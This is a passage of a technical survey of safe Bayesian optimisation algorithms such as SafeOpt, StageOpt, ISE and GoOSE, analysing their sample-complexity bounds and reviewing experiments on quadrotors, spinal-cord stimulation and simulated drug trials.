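Suppose the certified set has not changed since round t₀. Upper bounds can only fall and lower bounds can only rise, so no new expanders or maximisers can appear. The learner keeps choosing the widest interval from a shrinking list, and the width it finds cannot increase from one round to the next. Let w_j be the width in round j. It is at most 2β_jσ_{j−1}(x_j), where β_j is the multiplier that makes the intervals valid. Since w_t is the smallest width so far,

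(t − t₀) · w_t² ≤ Σⱼ w_j² ≤ 4β_t² Σⱼ σ²_{j−1}(x_j).

The remaining sum cannot be large, because a reading at an uncertain action is informative. The reading in round j provides ½ log(1 + σ²_{j−1}(x_j)/σ²) units of information about the function, and t readings together can provide at most γ_t. If the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1, every standard deviation s is at most 1, and the concavity of the logarithm gives

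s² ≤ log(1 + s²/σ²) / log(1 + σ⁻²).

The sum of the variances is therefore at most 2γ_t / log(1 + σ⁻²), and

w_t ≤ √(C₁β_t²γ_t / (t − t₀)), where C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²).

After about C₁β²γ/ε² rounds without growth, every interval on the list is at most ε wide. The certified set must then grow, unless it already contains the reachable safe set. To see why, suppose one more step of R_ε would add some action x. Then a certified action x′ satisfies g(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x′ is at least g(x′), so x′ is an expander and its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is therefore at least g(x′) − ε, which is enough to certify x.

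Each enlargement adds at least one action from R̄₀(S₀), so there can be at most |R̄₀(S₀)| enlargements, where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of actions in that set. The proof allows one more period at the end, in which the learner finds that nothing can be added.

### The theorem, with numbers

Sui and colleagues state the result for the expansion phase of StageOpt, which uses only the expanders. They assume that

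- the learner starts from a non-empty seed set of safe actions;
- each of the n safety functions has an RKHS norm of at most B and a known Lipschitz constant;
- the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian.

The proof also needs a finite set of actions. Let t* be the smallest whole number with

t* / (β²_{t*} γ_{nt*}) ≥ C₁(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, all trials are safe and the certified set contains the reachable safe set after at most t* rounds. The index is nt* because each round takes n readings. For SafeOpt-MC, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that also counts readings of the objective. They also prove that the recommended action's payoff is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set.

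The number t* appears on both sides of the condition, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. Because β² grows with γ, a solution requires roughly that γ², not just γ, grow more slowly than t. With a finite set of actions, γ grows only logarithmically, so the condition is always met eventually, though possibly only at a very large t.

One of the simulations in the StageOpt paper used a grid of 25 × 25 actions with a noise variance of 0.0025. Suppose the learner can reach all 625 actions and the tolerance is 0.1. Then C₁ = 8 / ln 401 ≈ 1.33, and

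t* ≥ 1.33 × 626 / 0.01 × β²γ ≈ 83,600 × β²γ.

The factor β²γ is large. The maximum information gain is at least ½ ln(1 + t/σ²), the information in t readings of a single action. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and a multiplier that suits this model, β²γ is at least 486 by the time the condition holds, so t* is more than 40 million. In the simulations, the expansion phase ended after at most 80 rounds, but nobody checked whether the learner had reached a tolerance of 0.1.

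The multiplier has to match the model, and the printed one does not. Sui and colleagues use the noise variance σ² as the regulariser in their formulas for the mean and standard deviation, but take their multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, which requires a regulariser slightly above 1. With σ² as the regulariser, the noise term in the general form of that theorem has no factor of σ. At σ = 0.05 the printed noise term is therefore about twenty times too small, and the theorem does not cover the resulting intervals. Another option is to keep the printed multiplier and use a regulariser of 1, but then C₁ becomes 8 / ln 2 ≈ 11.5 and the factor of 83,600 rises to about 720,000.

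C₁ poorly reflects how noise affects the number of readings needed. When σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, plain averaging needs a hundredth of the readings, but C₁ only falls from 1.73 to 0.87. This happens because of the inequality for s² in the proof. It is exact at s = 1, where the learner doesn't yet know anything about the action, but at s = σ = 0.1 it replaces a variance of 0.01 with 0.15. Most rounds in a long run have variances this small, so the theorem greatly overestimates their contribution.

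### Why the number of grid points is there

The factor |R̄₀(S₀)| enters because the proof allows for each enlargement adding only one action and for the learner starting again from nothing after each one, neither of which is realistic. In the running example, the theorem gives 17,700 × β²γ with 101 gains and 35,000 × β²γ with 201, although the cart, the noise and the tolerance are the same. The 322 measurements do not change, because each of the seven steps covers a distance of 0.15 whatever the spacing of the gains. In the sloping version, R̄₀(S₀) contains 78 gains, but twelve steps are enough to reach the end at tolerance 0.1.

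Counting differently removes the multiplication. The bound on the sum of squared widths holds for the whole run, including the rounds in which the set grows:

Σⱼ w_j² ≤ C₁β_T²γ_T for a run of T rounds.

At most C₁β_T²γ_T/ε² rounds can therefore have a width above ε. In any other round, all expanders have intervals at most ε wide. By the argument above, either the set grows in the next round or it already contains the reachable safe set. Growth can happen at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times, so the learner finishes after at most

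C₁β_T²γ_T/ε² + |R̄₀(S₀)|

rounds. The number of actions is now added to the main term instead of multiplying it. Even the addition is avoidable, because the learner can repeat the certification step without taking new readings until the set stops growing. For the grid of 625 actions, the same optimistic value of γ now gives about 37,000 rounds instead of 40 million. The effect of a finer grid survives only through γ, which hardly changes when the new actions are close to existing ones. The number is still large compared with 80, mainly because of β² and the loose treatment of small variances.

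### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

A valid Lipschitz constant is hard to obtain for an unknown function, and a kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule in practice. They certify an action if it belongs to the seed set, or if the lower bound of the Gaussian process at that action is above the threshold for every safety function. If all intervals contain the true values, any action that meets the lower-bound condition is safe, so the proof needs neither L nor an induction.

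The certified region can be smaller or larger than with a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the kernel has length scale 0.2, the multiplier is 2, and the learner has measured g at gain 0 so often that it knows the value there, 0.4, almost exactly. The lower bound is then above zero only up to gain 0.04, whereas L = 2 would certify gains up to 0.20. If the learner also knows that g is 0.4 at gain 0.03, the lower bound stays above zero up to about 0.12, because the two values together show that g is fairly flat. The Lipschitz bound doesn't reflect this flatness because it is extrapolated from one action at a time.

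This flexibility makes it harder to prove that the learner explores everything within reach. With a Lipschitz constant, a narrow interval at x′ is enough to certify every action within a certain distance. With a Gaussian process, the lower bound at a new action depends on all the readings and their errors, so narrow intervals inside the certified set do not by themselves determine the lower bounds outside it. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the simpler rule is safe, but not that it explores fully.

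In 2022, Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, proposed a way of choosing measurements that suits this rule. For any action z, the model gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The remaining doubt about z is the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest when p = ½. The algorithm, called ISE, looks for the certified action x at which a reading would, on average, reduce the doubt about some z the most. It searches over x and z together. Computing the average exactly is intractable, so ISE replaces the entropy with

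ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2)),

for which the average has a closed form. The replacement is accurate. When the mean is two standard deviations above the threshold, it gives 0.110 and the exact entropy is 0.109.

The theorem in the 2022 paper has no factor for the number of actions, but it also proves less. It assumes that the certified set has stopped expanding at some round, and that the posterior mean on this set is never larger than M in size. The variance then falls below any chosen level v everywhere on the set after N further rounds, where N is the smallest number with Cγ_N/N ≤ b(v) and

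b(v) = ln 2 · exp(−M²/(πv ln 2)) · [1 − √(σ²/(σ² + 2v/(π ln 2)))], C = ln 2 / (σ² ln(1 + σ⁻²)).

The result does not bound how long the expansion takes or show that the final set contains everything the learner could have reached. Bottero and colleagues leave a convergence result like SafeOpt's to future work.

The exponential also makes N extremely large. For the cart, with M = 0.4 and a target standard deviation of 0.05 (v = 0.0025), N is more than 10¹⁵ times γ. ISE scores a measurement by how much it reveals about safety. At a gain whose mean is eight standard deviations above the threshold, a measurement reveals almost nothing, so the theorem has to allow for a very long wait before the learner measures there. N is this large because the theorem requires a small variance everywhere, even deep inside the certified set, where expansion does not need such measurements.

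*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* proves the missing guarantee, but its bound again includes the size factor. It defines the reachable set without a Lipschitz constant. One step adds every action that would be certified by all Gaussian process models whose intervals contain the true function everywhere and have a half-width of at most ε on the current set. On a finite set of actions, ISE certifies everything that repeated steps can reach after N_S · N_ε rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. N_S is the number of truly safe actions, and N_ε contains the same exponential as before. N_S is at least as large as |R̄₀(S₀)| because it also counts safe actions the learner cannot reach. The printed condition for N_ε bounds the variance, but the proof needs a bound on the standard deviation, so N_ε should be larger than that condition gives when ε is small.

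ISE does much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Bottero and colleagues drew 100 random safety functions of two variables and gave each method 100 measurements per function. All methods certified actions by GP lower bounds with a multiplier of 2, and StageOpt used L only to decide which actions were expanders. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any tested value of L. On a simulated pendulum with two controller parameters, ISE certified essentially the whole safe set within 50 measurements. On a cart and pole with three parameters, ISE and StageOpt performed about equally well.

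A further test used the safety function e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is always positive but approaches 0.05 as x grows. When L was too small, StageOpt treated almost every action as an expander and wasted measurements where the function was high. When L was too large, the list of expanders became empty near the threshold, and the expansion stopped. Neither error affects safety in this setup, because the certificates do not use L.

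These experiments also show why a learner has to expand the certified set deliberately. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* compared its method with a standard optimiser restricted to certified actions. On 50 random functions, each used as both objective and safety function, the restricted optimiser did about as well as the safe methods, because promising actions were often at the edge of the certified set. When the objective and the safety function were independent, it did very poorly. It didn't measure at the edge where the payoff was low, so it never found the better actions beyond. An unrestricted optimiser violated the constraint hundreds of times as often as the safe methods.

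### Safe regions cut off from the seed

As the earlier example of a gap between the gains 0.30 and 0.60 showed, a Lipschitz argument cannot reach a safe region beyond unsafe actions. Suppose the cart's safety function in that example is

g(x) = 2(|x − 0.45| − 0.15).

The clearance g changes by exactly 2 per unit of gain, so L = 2 is valid. It is greatest at the gain 1, where g = 0.8. From the gain 0, where g = 0.6, one step with ε = 0.1 reaches (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.25. The true value there is 0.1, so the next step has length zero. Even with exact knowledge of g, the set would extend only to 0.30. The learner never tries the gains from 0.60 to 1, which are more than half of the safe ones. On the grid with spacing 0.01, R̄₀(S₀) has 31 gains, while N_S in the theorem for ISE is 72.

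More measurements help if the two regions are connected by a stretch where the margin g is small but positive, though not in this case. Suppose g is 0.02 along a stretch of length 0.1. The tolerance now has to be smaller than 0.02, or the steps have length zero. A smaller tolerance gives longer steps but requires more readings for each one. The total is lowest when the tolerance is two thirds of the margin, which gives 30 steps with 3,191 readings each, or about 96,000 readings. Where g is 0.4, a single step with 46 readings covers more than the length of this stretch. If the learner averages readings at separate gains in this way, the number of readings needed to cross grows roughly with the inverse cube of the margin, since the readings per step grow with the inverse square and the number of steps with the inverse. A Gaussian process can reduce that number by combining readings from neighbouring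 gains. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* includes a test of this kind, in which the learner has to pass through a region close to the threshold to find the best action. ISE got through, whereas SafeOpt was slow when L was too high or too low.

A learner needs another source of safety to reach a region that is completely cut off from the certified set. For robots, *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses a controller already known to be safe. The method starts like SafeOpt, but it also learns from which states of the robot this controller can take over and prevent a failure. It then tries parameters outside the certified set and switches to the safe controller if the robot's state comes close to the limit of where recovery is possible. If the trial ends without an intervention, the learner has found a new safe starting point and can explore from there. Under suitable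 conditions, the method finds the best safe parameters anywhere in the domain, including those that SafeOpt can never reach.

For the cart, this would mean trying the gain 0.65 and switching back to the gain 0 if the cart gets too close to the end of the track. The trial would be safe even if the gain 0.65 were unsafe. This works only if the learner can see the danger developing and the backup can still prevent it. That is usually impossible with a single dose of a drug, so the limit of SafeOpt still applies there.

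### Experiments with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt-MC on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor tracked by overhead cameras. They certified parameters as safe using only the GP's lower bounds, and they fixed the settings of its Matérn kernel before the flights. Fitting those settings to the data during the search could have made the confidence intervals too narrow.

In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned the two gains of a linear controller for moving one metre sideways, and each flight was scored over five seconds. Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive values that would certainly cause a crash. With a length scale of 0.05, this domain was 14 length scales wide in each direction. The search started at (−0.4, −0.4), a stable controller that performed poorly. The safety function was the performance itself, with a threshold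 meant to exclude controllers clearly worse than the initial one. After 30 flights, the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the threshold.

The first few flights stayed close to the starting point, where the algorithm needed repeated readings to certify anything. Later flights were further apart as the region grew, and the last ones concentrated around the best gains. The total of 30 flights is far fewer than any of the theorems would require, but the multiplier was fixed at 2, which roughly limits the failure probability of each flight and not that of the whole series. A normal variable has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below its mean. If all 30 flights had been at the edge of what this rule permits, and their errors had been independent, the chance of no violations would have been about one half.

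The second experiment used a nonlinear controller with a time constant and a damping ratio. At first the safety function was again the performance, this time measured only by how closely the quadrotor followed its target position. The algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3, which make the controller very aggressive and amplify errors in the sensor readings. The quadrotor crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the run. More measurements would not have prevented the crash, because the algorithm was certifying good tracking, which does not imply a safe flight.

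They then added a second safety function, the amount by which the quadrotor's highest angular velocity stayed below 0.5 radians per second. With this constraint, the expansion stopped before any violation occurred. The algorithm moved towards higher damping, which allowed somewhat faster control within the limit.

The margins in this experiment were small. The manoeuvre is difficult to fly with an angular velocity below 0.4, so the safety function was typically less than 0.1, while the assumed noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. With the kernel's prior standard deviation of 0.25 and an average reading of 0.1, certifying one pair of parameters from its own readings takes 5 flights at a multiplier of 2 and 26 at a multiplier of 5. Data from neighbouring parameters reduce both numbers, but much of the method's speed in practice comes from the smaller multiplier.

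In the last experiments, the quadrotor flew around a circle with a radius of one metre. The constraints were a tracking error of at most 0.2 metres and the same limit on angular velocity. After tuning the controller at 1 metre per second, the researchers added speed as an input to the model. In each round they chose the highest speed at which the model could certify at least one pair of parameters. Certificates at one speed thus led to certificates at slightly higher speeds, as one gain leads to the next for the cart. The quadrotor safely reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which it could no longer meet the limit on tracking error. Aggressive control tracked the circle best at low speed but became unsafe at high speed, and the algorithm moved to gentler settings.

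## Certifying the region first and optimising afterwards

SafeOpt-MC chose before each flight whether to enlarge the certified region or look for better gains inside it. StageOpt finishes enlarging the region before it starts optimising within it.

### The two phases of StageOpt

In the expansion phase, the learner measures the expander with the widest interval for any safety function. The phase ends when every expander's interval is narrower than ε. In the optimisation phase, the learner runs GP-UCB inside the certified set Sₜ, so it measures the action

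xₜ = argmax over x in Sₜ of μᶠₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσᶠₜ₋₁(x),

where μᶠ and σᶠ are the mean and standard deviation for the payoff f. The region can still grow during this phase if new readings happen to certify more actions, but this is unlikely.

GP-UCB stops measuring unpromising actions sooner than SafeOpt does. Suppose gain A has an estimated payoff of 0.6 with standard deviation 0.02, gain B has 0.4 with standard deviation 0.15, and the multiplier is 2. The upper bounds are 0.64 and 0.70, so GP-UCB measures B. If the estimate for B stays at 0.4, GP-UCB returns to A once the standard deviation at B is below 0.12. SafeOpt chooses B because its interval is wider, and excludes it only when its upper bound falls below A's lower bound of 0.56, which requires a standard deviation below 0.08.

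The theorem for the optimisation phase assumes that f has a norm of at most B and that the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian. Let ζ be the tolerance for the payoff, and let T₁ be the smallest whole number with

4√2 · β · √(γ/T₁) ≤ ζ,

where β and γ are the multiplier and the maximum information gain after T₁ readings of f. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the T₁ actions measured in this phase has a payoff within ζ of the best in the certified region.

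The proof compares the chosen action xₜ with the best certified action x*. Because xₜ has the highest upper bound, that bound is at least f(x*). The true payoff of xₜ is at most 2βₜσₜ₋₁(xₜ) below its upper bound, so the payoff lost in round t is at most 2βₜσₜ₋₁(xₜ). The same information argument as for the expansion phase limits the sum of these losses. If the average loss is at most ζ, at least one round has a loss of at most ζ.

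The theorem does not identify that round, but the learner does not need to know it. The proof shows that 2βₜσₜ₋₁(xₜ) is at most ζ in some round, so the lower bound on the payoff of that round's xₜ is at least f(x*) − ζ. A learner therefore meets the tolerance if it recommends the action with the highest lower bound it has computed in any round.

### Adding the two budgets

The total budget is T₀ + T₁, where T₀ is the length of the expansion phase. Each phase fails with probability at most δ, so both guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The table gives the budgets for one safety function on a grid of 625 reachable actions, with both tolerances at 0.1 and a regulariser close to 1. The product β²γ is for the safety function in the first column and for the payoff in the second.

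| | Expansion, T₀ | Optimisation, T₁ |
|---|---|---|
| As the theorems state it | 720,000 × β²γ | 3,200 × β²γ |
| Summing squared widths over the whole run | 1,150 × β²γ + 625 | 1,150 × β²γ |

According to the first row, certification takes more than two hundred times as many measurements as optimisation. Most of this difference comes from the factor for the number of actions, which a more careful count removes. In the second row, which uses that count for both phases, the main terms are equal.

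The theorems do not show that certifying the region first saves measurements, so evidence of any saving has to come from experiments. For SafeOpt-MC, one bound of the same form as T₀ covers both the expansion and the search for the best action.

### Reasons to keep the phases apart

SafeOpt-MC compares the width of the payoff's interval with the widths of the safety intervals. If an engineer records the cart's payoff in millimetres instead of metres, the payoff intervals become a thousand times wider, and the learner measures promising actions long before it does much to expand the safe region. Rescaling helps, but someone then has to decide how many newtons of gripping force should count as much as one degree of temperature. StageOpt never compares payoff widths with safety widths, although with several safety functions it still compares their widths with each other.

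Staging also allows the two quantities to be measured at different times, as in the clinical example with questions about comfort. The second phase can use any optimiser. Sui and colleagues replaced GP-UCB with two other common rules and saw similar behaviour.

They also replaced payoff readings with preferences, because patients often find it easier to compare two treatments than to score one. In a common model of such comparisons, a patient prefers x to x′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(f(x′) − f(x))). If the payoffs differ by 1, the patient chooses the better treatment 73% of the time. The safety readings remain numerical, since the safety guarantee depends on them.

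### Experiments with StageOpt

Sui and colleagues first tested StageOpt on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid. In each setting they drew 30 combinations of payoff and safety functions, and ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 iterations from each of ten random seeds. The safety functions had a tenth of the payoff's amplitude. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner, though the two performed similarly with a single safety function. A constrained optimiser had to hold each trial to a failure probability of 0.001 to give a comparable guarantee for the whole run, and was too cautious to find the best action.

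The expansion phase in these runs ended when the region had not grown for ten iterations, or after 80 iterations at the latest, instead of following the theorem. Growth can pause before the learner has certified everything within reach. If g is only 0.02 above the threshold and σ = 0.1, a learner that averages readings needs about 150 of them at one action before its lower bound reaches the threshold. A ten-iteration rule could stop such a learner long before that. So the simulations are evidence for a practical variant of StageOpt but provide little evidence about T₀.

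The second test was clinical and ran for 564 trials over ten weeks. A 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord of a patient with tetraplegia to improve grip. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns from preference feedback, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm sampled no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. If each trial counts as one iteration, expanding the safe region took between 53% and 71% of the trials.

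The trial shows that a patient can complete a certification phase of several hundred measurements. It is weaker evidence that StageOpt improved the therapy, because it had one patient and no control arm. Grip could have improved through ten weeks of practice and stimulation, whichever algorithm chose the patterns. The model assumes that the patient's response does not change over time, which Sui and colleagues name as a limitation. Nobody knew the true safe region, so the claim that the region was complete rests on the physicians' judgement.

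### Certifying only what the optimiser asks for

A learner that certifies everything within reach may take many measurements in regions that cannot contain the best action. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes GoOSE, an algorithm that certifies actions only when an optimiser selects them. The optimiser can be any existing method and need not take safety into account.

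GoOSE keeps two sets. The certified safe set uses the lower bounds on g. The optimistic set contains every action that repeated safe steps could reach if g were equal to its upper bound minus ε. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes an action from the optimistic set.
2. If the action is already certified, the learner measures its payoff and asks for another proposal.
3. Otherwise, the learner ranks the uncertified actions by how much they would help it reach the proposal, for example by the length of the remaining path. It takes the highest-ranked ones that it might be able to certify in one step from a certified action whose interval is still wider than ε.
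4. Among the certified actions that could provide this step, it measures g at the most uncertain one and updates both sets.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the proposal is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. Then it returns to step 1.

After each reading, GoOSE repeats the certification step until the certified set stops growing. If the existing bounds are enough to certify each action in a chain of 50 from the one before it, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one round, whereas an algorithm that takes one step per round needs 49.

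The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured action is safe. It also bounds the number of safety measurements by an expression of the same form as StageOpt's T₀, including the factor for the number of reachable actions. This bound holds for any ranking, including one that ranks all actions equally and makes GoOSE explore exhaustively, so it cannot show that GoOSE needs fewer measurements than exhaustive exploration. Apart from the safety measurements, the optimiser performs as if it had been given a fixed safe region from the start, and any convergence guarantee it has still applies in that region.

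Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, 40 of one variable and 10 of two. GoOSE had the lowest average loss of payoff, and its advantage was greater in two dimensions, where the boundary of the safe region contains more actions. But these tests used the same function for the objective and the safety constraint, so actions near the safety threshold had low payoffs, which penalised the algorithms that explored the boundary. The experiments also used a fixed multiplier of 3 and certified actions without a Lipschitz constant.

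How much GoOSE saves depends on how well the learner can predict payoffs outside the certified region. Suppose the cart's payoff is best at the gain 0.1 and existing data already rule out all gains above 0.30 as optimal. The learner then needs to certify only two steps, which takes 92 readings (46 per gain) instead of 322. If existing data don't constrain the payoffs at high gains, the upper bounds on those payoffs are large, and GP-UCB will select those gains. GoOSE must then certify gains all the way to the far end of the interval, as StageOpt does.

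GoOSE also suits problems with a fixed destination. In a simulation with real terrain data, a Mars rover had to reach a given location without crossing steep slopes. It could move only between neighbouring locations, a restriction that reinforcement learning generally has to handle. Averaged over 64 scenarios, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% of the samples that an exhaustive method needed. A competing method with no guarantee of finding a path needed 38%, but its exploration routes were much less demanding to travel.

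### Sampling at random inside the known safe set

The first phase does not have to expand the certified region by measuring at its edge. In SGP-UCB, the algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, the learner measures randomly chosen seed actions for T′ rounds and relies on the model to extrapolate from them. It then runs GP-UCB on all actions whose lower bound on g is above the threshold.

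This works if the seeds carry enough information about g everywhere else. Any kernel can be written as k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ(x) is a list of features of the action x. For a straight line g(x) = a + bx, the features are 1 and x. Let λ₋ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the seed actions. It is zero if the seeds leave some combination of the features unmeasured, in which case no number of readings is enough. If it is positive and the number of features is finite, the theorem requires

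T′ ≥ 8σ²β²/(λ₋ε²),

and also T′ ≥ (8/λ₋) ln(m/δ), where m is the number of features. Here ε is a margin: the learner competes with the best action for which g is at least h + ε. After T′ rounds, the standard deviation at this action is at most ε/(2β), so its lower bound is above the threshold.

Suppose we know that the cart's g is a straight line and that the gains 0 and 0.1 are safe. A learner can split its readings equally between the two and extrapolate to the gain 1 by taking ten times the average at 0.1 minus nine times the average at 0. The variance of this estimate is 362 times that of a plain average of all the readings. With 668 readings, the estimate is within 0.2 of the true value 0.4 with probability at least 95%, which is enough to certify the gain 1. The gains between 0 and 1 are then also safe, because a straight line that is nonnegative at both ends is nonnegative in between.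 If the gain 0.2 is also safe, the learner can use it instead of 0.1 and needs only 152 readings.

The stepwise plan took 322 readings, but it required only a Lipschitz constant. Extrapolation requires a much stronger model, and it takes many more readings when margins are small. If g(1) were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the two figures would rise sixteenfold, to about 10,700 and 2,400.

A linear function of d variables requires d seeds with linearly independent features. The squared-exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so the proof uses a finite approximation. With T total rounds, it requires on the order of (d + ln(T/ε))ᵈ seeds, which few applications can supply.

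Experiments with 100 actions in two dimensions confirm that the seeds matter. With 1 to 10 safe seeds, SGP-UCB performed poorly. With 11 to 20, StageOpt did comparatively well. With 21 to 25, when more than a fifth of the actions were known to be safe at the start, SGP-UCB did better than both StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, which could not reach the best action by Lipschitz steps. Unlike the other two, SGP-UCB certified actions using the Gaussian process alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first phase. As in StageOpt's simulations, the first phase ended at a plateau rather than at the theoretical T′, here after 20 iterations without growth or 100 in total.

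### Regret with a random first phase

SGP-UCB aims for low cumulative regret, which is the total payoff lost over T rounds compared with taking the best safe action every time. An algorithm is called no-regret if the average loss per round goes to zero. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regret of SGP-UCB is at most

M·T′ + √(C₁Tβ²γ_T),

where M bounds the difference in payoff between any two actions. The first term is the cost of the random phase and the second is the usual cost of GP-UCB. The theorem treats f and g as random draws from Gaussian processes. Its general formula for M is loose, giving 130 for 100 actions and δ = 0.05, while a standard tail bound for normal variables gives about 8.

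*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) analyses the linear case. An unknown vector θ determines both the loss θᵀx and the constraint θᵀAx ≤ c, where the matrix A and the limit c are known. The learner observes only the noisy loss, never the value of the constraint. A bound S on the length of θ implies that every action with ‖Ax‖ ≤ c/S is safe, so the learner does not need to be given a seed set. If c = 1, S = 2 and A is the identity matrix, these are the actions of length at most 0.5. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, samples at random from these actions before it starts to optimise.

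The learner's regret depends on the safety gap, the distance between the constraint's value at the best safe action and the limit c. If the learner knows the gap and it is positive, a first phase whose length grows only logarithmically with T is enough to certify the best action. The regret then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, as it would without a safety constraint.

If the gap is zero or unknown, the bound grows as T^(2/3). The best action may lie exactly on the boundary of the safe set, and then no finite number of readings certifies it. After T′ random rounds, the certified set falls short by an amount proportional to 1/√T′, and this shortfall adds to the loss in each remaining round. The total loss is roughly T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is proportional to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Amani and colleagues left open whether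 any algorithm can do better when the gap is zero.

### Why expansion costs payoff

SafeOpt keeps expanders as candidates however poor their payoff. In general, always measuring the most uncertain action is a good way to learn a function but not to collect payoff. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* illustrates this with a linear payoff and a known safe set. This rule cycles through the coordinate directions forever, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

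Because StageOpt stops expanding, its loss from expansion is bounded. Since f has a norm of at most B and the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1, no round can lose more than 2B, so the expansion phase loses at most 2B·T₀, which is constant for a fixed ε. The average loss relative to the best action in the reachable safe set at tolerance ε therefore goes to zero as T grows. But the proven T₀ can be tens of millions of rounds, and the guarantee has no practical value until T is much larger than that. To compete with the best action it could reach if it knew g exactly, the learner must also make ε smaller as T grows, which lengthens the expansion phase.

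### What monotonicity buys

The conflict disappears in problems where moving towards the safety limit also raises the payoff. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, study how to maximise a function f(s, x) without exceeding a limit h. The function never decreases as the safety variable s rises from 0 to 1, and s = 0 is safe for every x. In one of their examples, s is a drug dose, x is the patient's age on a scale from 0 to 2, and the toxicity is 1/(1 + exp(−5sx)). With a limit of 0.9, the highest safe dose is 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2.

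In each round, the algorithm M-SafeUCB finds the highest dose for each x at which the upper bound on f equals h. Among these candidates, it measures the one with the largest standard deviation. If the bounds are valid, the true value there is between h − 2βₜσₜ₋₁ and h, so the trial is safe and its loss compared with h is at most 2βₜσₜ₋₁. The proof for GP-UCB uses the same inequality, and the regret bound has the same form.

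The same measurements also certify the region. Once 2βₜσₜ₋₁ is at most ε at the chosen candidate, it is at most ε at all the others, since the chosen one has the largest standard deviation. The toxicity of every dose on the certified boundary is then within ε of the limit. Because toxicity is monotone in the dose, all lower doses are safe, and any safe dose above the boundary also has toxicity within ε of the limit. The number of rounds required is proportional to β²γ/ε², with no factor for the number of actions.

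Losalka and Scarlett present the missing factor as an advantage over SafeOpt. Part of that advantage comes from the proof, since a better count removes the factor from SafeOpt's bound as well. The more important benefits of monotonicity are that the learner needs no Lipschitz constant or list of expanders and can reach every safe action. However, the method must assume that s = 0 is safe for every x, which amounts to having a seed set that covers the whole range of x. A zero dose of a drug easily meets this condition.

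In the reported simulations, M-SafeUCB, SafeOpt and a purely exploratory method all stayed safe and identified the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB usually had the lowest regret. On a simulated pendulum, SafeOpt nearly matched it but took far more computing time.

Payoff and safety are often different functions, and a drug's benefit may peak below the highest safe dose. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, require only the safety function g to increase with s. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, drops any x that can no longer contain the best action, and measures at the edge of the certified region only where a better payoff might lie beyond it. The regret bound is proportional to

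(1 + L_f/L′_g) · (β_g√(Tγ_g) + β_f√(Tγ_f)),

where L_f is the fastest rate at which the payoff can rise with s, and L′_g is the slowest rate at which g can. The learner must know a bound on each. If it knows g to within 0.1 and g rises by at least 0.5 per unit of s, the highest safe value of s is uncertain by up to 0.2. A payoff that rises by at most 1 per unit can then be up to 0.2 higher at the true limit than at the certified one. When g is nearly flat, the uncertainty about the limit becomes very large, and Losalka and Scarlett argue that some such condition is unavoidable in general.

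In tests on a simulated trial of two drugs and a synthetic function with several local optima, M-SafeOpt took no unsafe actions and its average regret fell steadily, while SafeOpt-MC and the exploratory method continued to measure actions with poor payoffs. The two older methods also performed well when the score counted only the best dose found for each x and ignored the payoffs lost along the way. M-SafeOpt left parts of the safe region uncertified because better payoffs there were impossible. This saves measurements if the learner only needs the best action, but it is a drawback if the full safe region is needed, for example because the objective may change later.

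## Certifying a finished policy on fresh data

Held-out certification tests a single policy, so it suits a physician who will use only one stimulation setting and doesn't need to know every safe one. The tester fixes the policy, runs it n times under independent conditions and counts the failures. The tester accepts the policy if an upper confidence bound on its failure rate is no higher than a chosen limit p.

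The simplest version accepts only if no run fails. If the true failure rate is above p, the chance that all n runs succeed is less than (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester therefore accepts such a policy with probability at most δ if

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

For δ = 0.05, this gives 59 runs for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or about 3/p runs for a limit of p.

### When some runs fail

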